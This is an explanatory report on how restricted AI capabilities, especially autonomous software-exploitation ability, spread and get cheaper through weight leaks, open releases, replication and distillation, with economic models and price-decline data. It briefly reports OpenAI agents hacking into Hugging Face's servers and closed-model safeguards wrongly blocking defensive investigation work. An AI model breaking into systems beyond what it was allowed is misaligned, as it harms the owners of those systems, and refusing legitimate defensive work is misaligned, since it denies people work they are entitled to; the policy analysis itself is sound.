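# How fast restricted AI capabilities spread and get cheaper after a leak or open release

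## How a restricted capability gets out, and what "widespread" means

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could build working attacks on software by itself, and let only selected security teams use it. By the end of August the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, a model anyone could download. When Anthropic tested both models on the same set of flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

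A restricted capability is something an AI system can do that its developer offers to nobody, only to vetted users, or only behind safeguards. What Mythos Preview could do is one example. Companies restrict capabilities to protect a commercial lead or to keep a dangerous tool from people who would misuse it, and often for both reasons. Other developers may catch up, and sometimes a copy gets out. How soon outsiders obtain the capability, and what they then pay, depends on what exactly gets out. The figures also depend on which event counts as the end of the restriction, so two people can give very different figures for the same model and both be right.

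### What a developer can hold back

A trained AI model is in practice a large file of numbers called weights, each of which sets how strongly one small processing unit in the model affects another. During training, a program runs the model on billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, estimates that the first and most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

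Inference means running the finished model to get an answer. Each run takes computing power, but far less than training did. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) therefore concludes that many more people have the means to misuse an advanced model than to create one. It adds that using such a model still tends to require data-centre hardware, which people can rent, because consumer machines are seldom powerful enough.

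Most people use a model through a service, sending requests over the internet to the developer's computers, which run the model and return only the answer. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service or a licensed one. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, and whoever has the weights can run and alter the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws the same distinction. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, compared a model to a helper, saying that some companies control all your dealings with the helper while others let you take the helper home.

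An open-weight release usually includes less than an open-source one. Developers commonly publish the weights but withhold the training data and code, so users can change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). The weights are the part that matters for the spread of a capability.

Developers can restrict an unpublished model to different degrees. The strictest is internal use, where nobody outside the company can send the model a request. In 2025, an unreleased experimental OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level. OpenAI announced that result, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts internally deployed systems among those that outsiders know least about, and the public may learn of a capability late or never.

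A looser arrangement admits vetted users. Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview to give them a head start on attackers, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company also published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model it did not sell.

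The loosest restriction lets anyone use the model but adds safeguards that block certain requests, so users can't reach some of the model's capabilities. When NIST, the US standards agency, compared the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 with closed American models, it switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most they could do. The public versions run with those safeguards on, so the scores can reflect capabilities that ordinary customers can't get. One model can also have two levels of access. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations may use, is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards.

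### Four routes out

A capability can get past these restrictions through theft or leak of the weights, deliberate open release, independent replication, or distillation. These routes differ mainly in how much of the training cost the recipient avoids.

Whoever steals the weights, or receives a leaked copy, gets the original model at full strength without paying to develop it. They still have to pay for the computing power to run it and the staff to set it up, and a thief also has to pay for the break-in. Anderljung and colleagues note that theft is feasible before the developer has released anything, so an outsider may hold a model that the public has not yet heard of. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because a government that had stolen a model would have good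 reason to keep quiet, and the same report cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers.

Public leaks are easier to see than quiet thefts. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week users had posted them on several websites. Anyone could then download the weights, whereas a quiet theft gives a model to only one more party.

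A deliberate open release also gives the recipient the original weights, this time with instructions. The download page for *GLM-5.3* on Hugging Face, a central public library of AI models, includes ready-made commands for loading the model in common software. The user still has to pay for inference, on either owned or rented machines. A licence can forbid some uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt how far anyone can enforce such terms. Meta's open-weight models, for example, were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes that their licence prohibited.

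One argument for publishing weights anyway is that open models help defenders. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that these models help people find and fix vulnerabilities. CBS News reports that after OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the safeguards on closed models had wrongly classified the work as an attack.

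In independent replication, another developer trains a different model to do the same job without copying any files from the original. That developer may know little more than that the capability is possible, and pays for its own chips, data and researchers. Later attempts can need less than the first. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, in November 2020. Two years later a group of researchers published OpenFold, a similarly capable model that took much less data to train. Anderljung and colleagues judged in 2023 that other teams commonly matched or improved on newly announced results within one to two years, because many of the best models relied on simple techniques and freely available data. Outsiders gain from replication only if the second developer opens its model, as the OpenFold group did; otherwise two developers control access instead of one.

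Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, to pass on the teacher's abilities. The recipient gets an imitation that can keep much of the teacher's skill in the areas the training covered. The recipient pays for the teacher's answers, a model to start from and a comparatively small training run.

The reported cost of copying a model's capabilities can look very low because it leaves out the cost of training the model the copy was built on. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 on Alpaca, an attempt to recreate ChatGPT from the answers of an OpenAI model. They started from LLaMA, and the $600 doesn't include what Meta had spent on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one DeepSeek model on the outputs of another. That figure also excludes the initial training, for which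 the report has no figure.

Distillation also requires access to the teacher model's outputs, so outsiders cannot distill a model that is used only internally. Imitation alone does not directly carry a student model past the best existing models. It is often hard for outsiders to establish whether distillation took place, and methods for tracing one model's descent from another are still a research topic. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, might be an illegal distillation of two American models. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, and the claim is unproven.

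### Three dates for one capability

A capability can be called widespread from any of three dates. The earliest is first unrestricted availability, when an outsider can get the capability without asking anyone. This is normally the day the weights of a capable model appear online, because nobody can enforce the safeguards trained into a model once its weights are public. If the weights come from a different developer, the open-model lag is the time between the closed model reaching that level and an open-weight model reaching it.

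The next milestone is the date when a particular user can afford the capability, which can be defined only after specifying the user, the task and the budget. The user reaches it when the fixed-capability price, the cost of obtaining a stated level of performance at a given date, falls to that budget.

Actual use is a third matter. It depends on skill and motive as well as money, and observers mostly have to infer it. Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, which they take as a sign of quick diffusion. Downloads show interest but don't measure use, since a single copy might serve thousands of people or never be opened. Some of the ten models were also about 400 times larger than others, so the ranking mixes very different capabilities.

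The dates can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a closed model can first audit a small business's software in month 0, and an open-weight model matches it in month 8. A month's worth of audits on the open model costs $4,000 at first, and the price halves every four months. A bank can afford this immediately, in month 8. A three-person consultancy with $500 a month to spend has to wait for three halvings, until month 20, and a hobbyist with $125 a month waits for five, until month 28. In general, if the price starts at P and halves every h months, a user with a monthly budget B smaller than P can afford the capability h × log₂(P/B) months after the release. If one consultancy in ten is doing such audits by month 30, the "diffusion time" among consultancies could correctly be 8, 20 or 30 months, depending on whether it ends when the open model is released, when a small consultancy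 can afford the audits, or when a tenth of consultancies are doing them.

Something similar happened with StyleGAN, an Nvidia model that generates photorealistic faces. Nvidia described it in December 2018 and released it openly in February 2019. Later that year, fake social media accounts with StyleGAN faces came to light. Anderljung and colleagues list its time to proliferate as "immediate", which is correct for the model file but doesn't show when the abuse began.

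The starting date for measuring spread can also vary. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind announced Gopher, which did better on a wide range of tests, nineteen months later. But Gopher's documentation suggests that DeepMind had developed it by December 2020, only seven months after GPT-3's announcement.

Which date matters depends on the attacker. The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, during which defenders can repair software or otherwise prepare. Against a well-funded state, the buffer ends by the time the capability is first available without restrictions, and earlier if the state has stolen the weights. Against petty criminals, it may last until they can afford the capability or until someone sells them a tool that needs no skill.

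### Why nobody can recall a release

A company can correct a fault in a closed model for every user at once, ban an account or shut the service down. Once other people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can do none of this to their copies, and it cannot make them install a corrected version. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model from their sites, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards as a significant barrier for casual users. A determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere, and that copy will be identical to the original.

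Recall is even harder across borders, because a takedown order in one country does not bind people who hold the file in another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risks after a release as international and irreversible, so it treats misuse of open-weight models as a concern for all countries. Partial withdrawals also tend to come too late. The Stanford group took Alpaca offline over worries about cost and safety, but the code and documentation needed to reproduce it stayed on GitHub.

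A model can also become more capable after its release. Anderljung and colleagues list ways users have improved existing models, including further training, access to tools such as search engines, and instructions to reason step by step. A developer may therefore release a model that passed its tests and learn of a danger when it is too late to correct.

Waiting is valuable to a developer because publishing a model's weights can't be undone. Z.ai announced a two-week delay before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Waiting is much less valuable once someone else has published an equivalent model. Some developers and policymakers therefore look at marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The *International AI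 Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk but together add a great deal.

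## Economic theory: what copying removes from the cost, and what it leaves

Economists call a good nonrival when one person can use it without leaving less for anyone else. A recipe is nonrival, unlike a loaf of bread. Most of the expense of a nonrival good is the first-copy cost, which is the cost of making the first working example. The marginal cost is what each further copy adds. Once a developer has paid to train an AI model, the marginal cost of duplicating the file is little more than the storage and the internet connection.

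Whoever pays for the first copy has to recover that cost, but a rival that can copy the product doesn't, so it can charge less. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) describes patents as an attempt to settle this conflict by giving the inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the invention. Developers of closed models get a similar monopoly by keeping the weights on their own computers, but it has no fixed term and lasts until somebody else has the weights or trains an equivalent model.

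Running the model is different, because a chip can handle only so many requests at a time. An outsider's total bill is A + S + n × v, where A is the cost of obtaining a trained model, S the cost of setting it up, n the number of tasks and v the cost of running it on each task. A leak cuts A to almost nothing, but the outsider still has to pay S and n × v.

In an invented example, training a model costs $100 million (A), other fixed costs are $50,000 (S), and running the model costs $2 per task (v). A firm with 10,000 tasks would pay $100.07 million if it had to train the model itself, but $70,000 with a leaked copy. A user with a billion tasks would spend $2 billion on running the model either way, so the leak would cut that user's total cost by less than 5 percent. Leaks make the most difference to people who could never have paid for training and want to use the model on a modest scale.

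### Cheaper training and its two effects

Capabilities also spread without any copying, because training keeps getting cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) model this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. A developer invests an amount i in computing power, or compute. Hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, determines how many operations the investment buys, b = f_h(i). Algorithmic efficiency then determines the model performance those operations produce, p = f_a(b). They call the combined function, p = f_a(f_h(i)), compute efficiency. Chip makers improve f_h and researchers improve f_a, so the same investment buys more performance each year.

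Performance here means a direct technical measurement, such as the share of images a model classifies correctly. A capability is something useful or harmful that the model can do as a result, such as solving coding problems. Performance tends to improve smoothly, while a capability may appear abruptly and is harder to predict.

Hardware and algorithmic improvements multiply. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, a factor of 1.4 a year. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the operations needed to reach a given accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a factor of 2.5 a year. Together these would cut the cost of a fixed result by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Actual costs fell at a similar rate. Training a model to classify 93 percent of images correctly in ImageNet, a standard test collection,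 cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which is a drop by a factor of about 3.8 a year. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the algorithmic figure also comes from ImageNet.

When compute efficiency rises, reaching a given performance takes less investment, so more people can afford it (the access effect). A given investment also buys higher performance, for the leader as much as for anyone else (the performance effect).

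Pilz and colleagues illustrate the effects with three developers: a large investor working at the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the company, and later the individual. By then, the large investor can train models that do much more.

This pattern holds only while better performance is valuable. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress hardly matters to their users. On a task with such a ceiling, the leader gains little from the performance effect, while the access effect lets others catch up. But in contests such as financial trading or litigation, a slight edge over an opponent can be worth a great deal.

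The basic model assumes that every developer's spending stays constant, that all developers benefit equally from new efficiencies, and that each can use only the models it has trained. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Large investors have been doubling their spending on training every two years, which widens their lead. They have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023, so outsiders have to rediscover its improvements or hire people who know them. Relaxing the third assumption helps outsiders, who may be able to use models they didn't train if a developer publishes the weights or a thief steals them.

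Some dangerous capabilities may never be expensive to develop. Pilz and colleagues note that training AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure model, took about a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The cost of training therefore does little to stop people from developing specialised biological models of that kind.

Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for much the same thing as the adaptation buffer. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz expect this period usually to be short, even when leaders don't share their models. They want leading developers to test for dangers, warn governments and use their stronger models to build defences before weaker models catch up. But if a developer doesn't notice a dangerous capability straight away, part of the period passes before anyone starts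 preparing. A stronger model may also be little help to the defender. In Pilz and colleagues' example, an excellent protein model can't easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one.

### How long replication takes without a leak

The sum that gave the small consultancy's wait for cheaper software audits also works for training. If a capability costs C to train when it first appears, and that cost falls by a factor of k every year, an outsider with a budget B can afford it once C / k^t, the cost after t years, has fallen to B. This happens after

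t = ln(C/B) / ln(k)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a capability that first cost $100 million, the waits are:

| Outsider's budget | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.1 years | 1 year | 0.6 years |
| $1 million | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| $100,000 | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |

Because of the logarithm, large differences in budget change the wait relatively little. Someone with a tenth of the budget waits 2.1 years longer at k = 3 and about seven months longer at k = 60. An error in C also has a limited effect. If the capability really cost $200 million, the wait at k = 3 grows by less than eight months. The choice of k matters more, and the value of k depends on the task and the method of measurement.

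The formula also shows how a leader's position can be secure while its capabilities spread quickly. If a leader always spends $100 million on a model and a follower always spends $1 million, the follower reaches each of the leader's achievements 4.2 years late when k is 3 and two years late when k is 10. In both cases the leader can put a hundred times as much computing into its next model, so little changes commercially. But people who need to prepare for a dangerous capability have less than half as much time when k is 10. If the leader doubles its spending every two years and the follower's budget stays flat, the delay at k = 3 grows by about four months with each year's new capabilities.

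Most outsiders will not train a model themselves, so the right budget to put into the formula is often that of the richest developer willing to publish the weights. At k = 3, a hobbyist with $1,000 would have to wait more than ten years to afford a $100 million training run. If a developer with $20 million is willing to train an equivalent model and publish it, the hobbyist would have a copy after about a year and a half.

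These estimates are rough because costs don't fall at a constant rate, money is not the only obstacle, and k may be lower for outsiders than for leaders that keep their best methods secret. Pilz and colleagues point out that large training runs require sophisticated engineering, so a developer with enough computing power can still fail.

A leak immediately reduces the training term to zero, whatever the values of C, B and k. An outsider who would have waited 4.2 years but gets the weights three months after the model first appears has the model almost four years sooner. But the leak doesn't change the outsider's budget, so the wait begins again with the leader's next model unless that one leaks too.

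### What imitation cost in older industries

A rival that rebuilds a product without waiting for costs to fall can still save money by learning from whoever made it first. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield describes the first study to measure this saving, which he published with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner in 1981. They collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the north-eastern United States. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the original company estimated what imitation would take.

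Mansfield and his co-authors counted every cost of bringing an imitation to market, including research, prototypes, factory equipment, the start of production and marketing, and inventing around any patent the innovator held. Imitation cost on average about 65 percent of what the innovator had spent and took about 70 percent of the time, measured from the start of the imitator's own research. But for about half the products, the cost ratio was either below 40 percent or above 90 percent. For about one in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original, often because the innovator's long experience with related products had given it know-how that its patents didn't disclose.

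Patents slowed imitators only modestly. Rivals copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years, and companies estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 percent. The increase was larger for drugs, at about 30 percent, because without a patent a competitor could often work out a new drug's composition cheaply and begin making it.

Information got out faster than products did. In 1985 Mansfield reported, using data from 100 American firms, that rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and had detailed information about the product or process itself within about a year. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures the spread of ideas by citations and finds longer delays, with the most common lag between firms being 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Both results can be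 right, since a company may know about a rival's work for years before building on it.

Levin and colleagues surveyed a much broader sample, asking 650 research managers in 130 lines of business what it typically cost to duplicate a competitor's innovation. For a major new product without a patent, the most common answer was 51 to 75 percent of the innovator's research cost, in 58 of the 127 lines of business with usable data. The figure was below 25 percent in only five. These answers are informed opinions, and managers within the same industry often disagreed, but they fit Mansfield's average. The managers also rated independent research the most effective way to learn about a rival's new products, slightly ahead of taking the product apart, so copying usually meant repeating much of the work.

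In AI, the closest match to these imitators is a company that trains its own model to equal a competitor's. It can expect to learn early what the competitor is working on and to save part of the cost. The saving does little to shorten the wait for an outsider who can't afford training yet. Cutting C by 35 percent brings forward the date they can afford it by about five months at k = 3 and two months at k = 10. This comparison slightly understates how much outsiders gain from others' work, because some of the yearly fall in costs comes from methods that leaders have published or accidentally revealed.

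These studies cover nothing equivalent to leaked weights. Mansfield's imitators acted legally and had to build and equip production lines even when they knew exactly what to make. Someone with the weights already has the finished product and can copy it at almost no cost. In the invented example above, the leaked copy cost the firm less than a tenth of 1 percent of what training would have. The imitators were also established companies in the same trade, so the figures don't measure what imitation would have cost a newcomer. Know-how still matters for AI, at least for a rival that trains its own model, because the weights don't contain the engineers' experience.

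Quick imitation also did not stop companies from innovating. The firms in Mansfield's sample kept launching products that others could copy for two-thirds of the cost or less, mainly because they expected to profit even if imitators appeared within a few years. For the same reason, AI developers may keep funding frontier models whose capabilities soon spread.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

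If dangerous capabilities will spread anyway, governments must choose between fighting the spread and preparing for it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed fighting it by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner agrees with them that AI could help terrorists attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she rejects the conclusion that governments should try to keep such models out of reach indefinitely.

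Her argument depends on whether a policy targets the frontier or a fixed capability. The frontier is the most advanced systems at any time, which need enormous computing clusters that a government can find and count. A fixed capability is something like the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox. Its cost keeps falling, so over time the controls have to cover more people, each with less equipment. Limits on chip exports might reduce the number of countries that can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they won't prevent someone from keeping eight chips at home.

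Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants but eventually have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In reality, the amount needed has not shrunk this way. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly argues that nuclear controls were enforceable to some degree because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, though they still took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

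Toner instead proposes making the most of the adaptation buffer, while people know what attackers will soon be able to do. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new capabilities into defensive software early, and planning for recovery. For biological attacks, she includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these as sketches, not expert recommendations. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued for this kind of work in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), defining it as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. They add that controlling diffusion gets harder as the number of developers grows, and blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

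Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases of new capabilities, which she supports as a limited form of nonproliferation. Researchers can also get better at forecasting new capabilities, so that preparation starts before the first model has them. In 2025 she thought early preparation was already possible for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its models as close to being able to do so.

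A buffer helps only if defenders use it, because owning a better model doesn't by itself repair anyone's software. A reader who commented on Toner's essay pointed out that frontier models can protect people from weaker ones only if someone prepares the defences first. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short or the work too hard, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

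Suppose a power company needs three years to replace its vulnerable control software, and an attacker with $1 million wants a capability that first cost $100 million. If the cost falls by a factor of 3 each year (k = 3), the attacker can afford it after 4.2 years, so the company will finish in time if it starts within the first 14 months. If k is 10, the attacker can afford it after two years, and the company can't finish in time even if it starts on the first day. If the capability leaks six months after it appears, a company that started on the first day would still be two and a half years from finishing, and it would probably have had no warning of the leak.

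## Price records for a fixed level of capability

How long an outsider waits for a capability depends heavily on how fast its cost falls, and the longest records of that decline are the prices AI companies charge. They usually charge per million tokens, which are small chunks of text, from a few letters to a short word, that a model reads or writes. Companies replace their models every few months, so comparing one year's price list with the next doesn't separate price cuts from improvements in the models.

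A fixed-capability price series tracks how the price of a given level of capability changes over time. The analyst picks a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, and a score on it. For each date, the analyst records the price of the cheapest model on sale that reaches that score.

Suppose the score is 70 percent. In January, the only model that reaches it costs $10 per million tokens. A $3 model comes out in May but scores 66 percent, so the series stays at $10. In September a $2 model scores 71 percent, and the series drops to $2. If the price goes from P₀ to P₁ in m months, it has fallen by a factor of (P₀/P₁)^(12/m) a year.

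Stanford University's AI Index 2025, a yearly statistical report, tracked the price of AI performing at the level of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. This 286-fold drop over 23 months is equivalent to about 19-fold a year, or a halving every 2.8 months. At that rate, someone who could pay only a tenth of the original price would have waited about nine months.

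One score on one test may not be typical. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends, applied the same method to six benchmarks over three years. The price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other performance levels, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. A tenfold fall takes about 13 months at the slowest of these rates and four at the fastest. The steepest falls came in the last year of the data, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would continue.

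### Price per token and price per task

People buy tokens to get a job done, and the price of a finished job depends on two more numbers:

price per completed task = (tokens per attempt × price per token) / success rate

Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens per attempt at a task, so each attempt costs 2 cents. A newer model costs only $4 per million tokens but uses 20,000 tokens of reasoning, so each attempt costs 8 cents. The token price has fallen by 60 percent, but the price of an attempt has quadrupled. If the old model succeeds once in ten attempts and the new one nine times in ten, a completed task costs on average 20 cents on the old model and about 9 cents on the new one.

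Success rates affect the cost of restricted capabilities because many of the tasks are hard. In Anthropic's test on the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 needed about eight attempts per working attack, so a working attack cost about eight times as much as a single attempt.

The average cost per task can rise even when a developer cuts one of its prices. Anthropic charged 75 percent less to store text for reuse with Claude Fable 5.1 than with Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, still measured a higher average cost per task for the new model ($3.69) than for the old one ($3.14), because the new model's answers and reasoning cost more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026).

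Models produce longer outputs partly because they are doing harder tasks. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, makes new tasks possible largely by letting the model make good use of longer outputs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, likewise attributes the rise in cost per task to longer tasks. It estimates that, on tasks a model completes half the time, the model costs roughly 3 percent as much as a person, and that this share has not grown as models have improved. If the same held for attacks, running the model would seldom cost an attacker more than hiring someone.

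### Pricing whole tasks

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compares the prices of complete benchmark runs instead of the prices of tokens. The researchers took the lowest available price for each model from old price lists in the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model had used on the test. Their largest sample has 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level physics, chemistry and biology. They also used a mathematics competition and SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair for which they had only 21 prices.

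They discarded any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since a careful buyer would have no reason to choose it. To the rest they fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is time in years. The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price when the score stays the same, so a β₂ of −2.3 means that the price falls tenfold a year.

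Prices fell five- to tenfold a year on the science and mathematics tests. The estimate for software was similar but much less certain. Rates varied widely around the average. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Gundlach and colleagues say their rates are lower than Epoch AI's earlier ones because they count the extra tokens that newer models use, their data leave out the market's first years, and they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

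In September 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate that also accounts for the number of tokens used. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

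Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of capability. They initially drop 66 percent a quarter, or 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate has slowed to 32 percent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. A tenfold drop takes about six months at the initial rate and eighteen at the later one. A single yearly rate therefore understates the early declines and overstates the later ones. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level, until competitors arrive and the technology improves.

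One of their examples falls in the fast phase. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The price fell roughly 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year, far faster than the average.

The comparison with other technologies is weaker than the headline suggests. It rests on one GPQA Diamond score, and the AI figures before 2023 are extrapolations supported by outside research, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*.

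### A much slower index

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much slower decline than Epoch AI does. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and built a capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores. One index, which followed each model's own price from month to month, fell by 7 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Another, which used a regression to estimate the monthly price of a constant level of capability, fell by about 40 percent a year (95 percent interval, 10 to 59 percent). A 40 percent fall is a factor of 1.7, compared with Epoch AI's 13.

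The two indices differ because companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale and instead release a better one at a similar price. The average listed price rose slightly over the period, so the whole decline in the second index came from more capable models. Half of that decline came in two months, February and September 2025, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

Du (2026) also finds slow price declines in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, which tracks prices by market tier. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, falling 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. A tier does not hold capability fixed, because today's economy model can do more than last year's.

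Zhu's and Epoch AI's estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Zhu's index covers the whole market, while a buyer who needs a particular score can choose the cheapest model that reaches it. This can't fully explain the gap, because when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price per token still fell just 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level.

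Token use may explain more of it. Epoch AI takes the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and number of tokens, so its series includes the savings when a new model reaches an old score with a much shorter answer. Zhu's data can't be used to test this, because the token counts all date from July or August 2026 and cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs. The first version of Zhu's paper gave a result for the price per task, but the revised version withdraws it.

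Another possible cause is that training data included benchmark questions. A cheap new model may then score above its real ability and appear to reach the fixed level of capability too early, which makes the recorded price fall too fast. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the nine benchmarks the test could check. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but in one version of the calculation it reduced the yearly price fall from 59 to 32 percent. The same problem would exaggerate the price falls reported by Epoch AI and by Gundlach and colleagues.

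| Source | What it prices | Period | Fall per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's AI Index, in PYMNTS | Tokens, GPT-3.5 level | Nov 2022–Oct 2024 | 19-fold | 9 months |
| Epoch AI | Tokens, six benchmarks | About three years to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold | 4 to 13 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark runs | Apr 2024–Nov 2025 | 5- to 10-fold | 12 to 17 months |
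| Roodman and Bye | Benchmark questions | 2023–2026 | 13-fold | 11 months |
| Zhu | Tokens, adjusted for capability | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | 1.7-fold | 54 months |

For someone who needs a particular capability and can switch models freely, the most relevant range is a 5- to 13-fold price drop per year, because those studies measure the price of the whole answer. Real work probably gets cheaper more slowly because, as a commenter on Roodman and Bye's article noted, it also involves retries, software around the model and a person who checks the result. These extra costs may be smaller for some attacks on software, since an attacker can often test automatically whether an attack works.

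The price of an existing capability can fall while the price of the newest one rises. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, roughly half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending per run. An outsider who obtains a new model on its first day may therefore pay more to run it than later users will pay for the same capability.

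### Why the price falls

Several changes can make the same score cheaper. Newer chips perform more operations per dollar. Better training methods let a smaller model, which needs fewer operations per token, match a larger one. Companies also learn to serve models more efficiently, for instance by processing many customers' requests together or by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits. When competition increases, sellers may also accept smaller profit margins.

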